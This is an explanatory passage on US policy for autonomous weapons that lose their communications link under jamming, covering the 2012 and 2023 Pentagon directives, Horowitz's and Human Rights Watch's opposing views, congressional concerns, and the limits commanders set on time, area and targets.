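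Under the general rule, a weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement." A weapon with no link can't obtain that input, so it must stop the attack if it can't stay within those limits, but this rule doesn't require it to stop just because the link is gone.

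The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to choose and attack new targets on their own after losing communications. The 2023 version no longer states this requirement, but senior officials must still approve most weapons with an autonomous mode before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

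The 2023 version also limits where weapons can attack, not only for how long. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) concludes that the Pentagon therefore can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also points out that people no longer have to be in the same place as a defensive weapon they supervise. Jamming might prevent someone supervising over a network from shutting the weapon down, whereas a person beside it could still do so by hand.

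This text may no longer be current. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, with a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision schedule. In late July, Tan described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

### The dispute over attacking under jamming

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, argues that US forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications and therefore need autonomous weapons. One of his examples is a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then finds the target. Nobody can call the missile back, but Horowitz considers human judgment before launch sufficient, as it is for existing radar-guided missiles.

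Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on all autonomous weapons that target people. It objects that the US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The proposed ban would rule out a drone that begins hunting people when its link fails, though Human Rights Watch's case for the ban doesn't depend on jamming.

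The 2026 order has revived the argument in Congress. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians.

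Much of the disagreement depends on how much the situation can change between the last human decision and the strike. A drone approaching a truck its pilot has already marked may arrive within seconds. A drone that loses its link and searches a road for half an hour at 100 km/h covers 50 km, and in that time a bus may join the traffic or soldiers may surrender. Horowitz accepts that surroundings matter and expects autonomy to work better against ships and aircraft than against individual people. He considers an autonomous tank among the hardest systems to build and test.

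The enemy can defeat a weapon by jamming it if the weapon always stops its attack when the link fails. If the weapon is instead allowed to choose new targets only after the link fails, the enemy can decide when human supervision ends. Continuing toward a target that a person has already marked is easier to justify than starting a new search. If a force does allow a search, the commander should set its limits before launch, such as warships only, within a particular stretch of open sea, for at most ten minutes. The force should also have tested the weapon under jamming in similar conditions.
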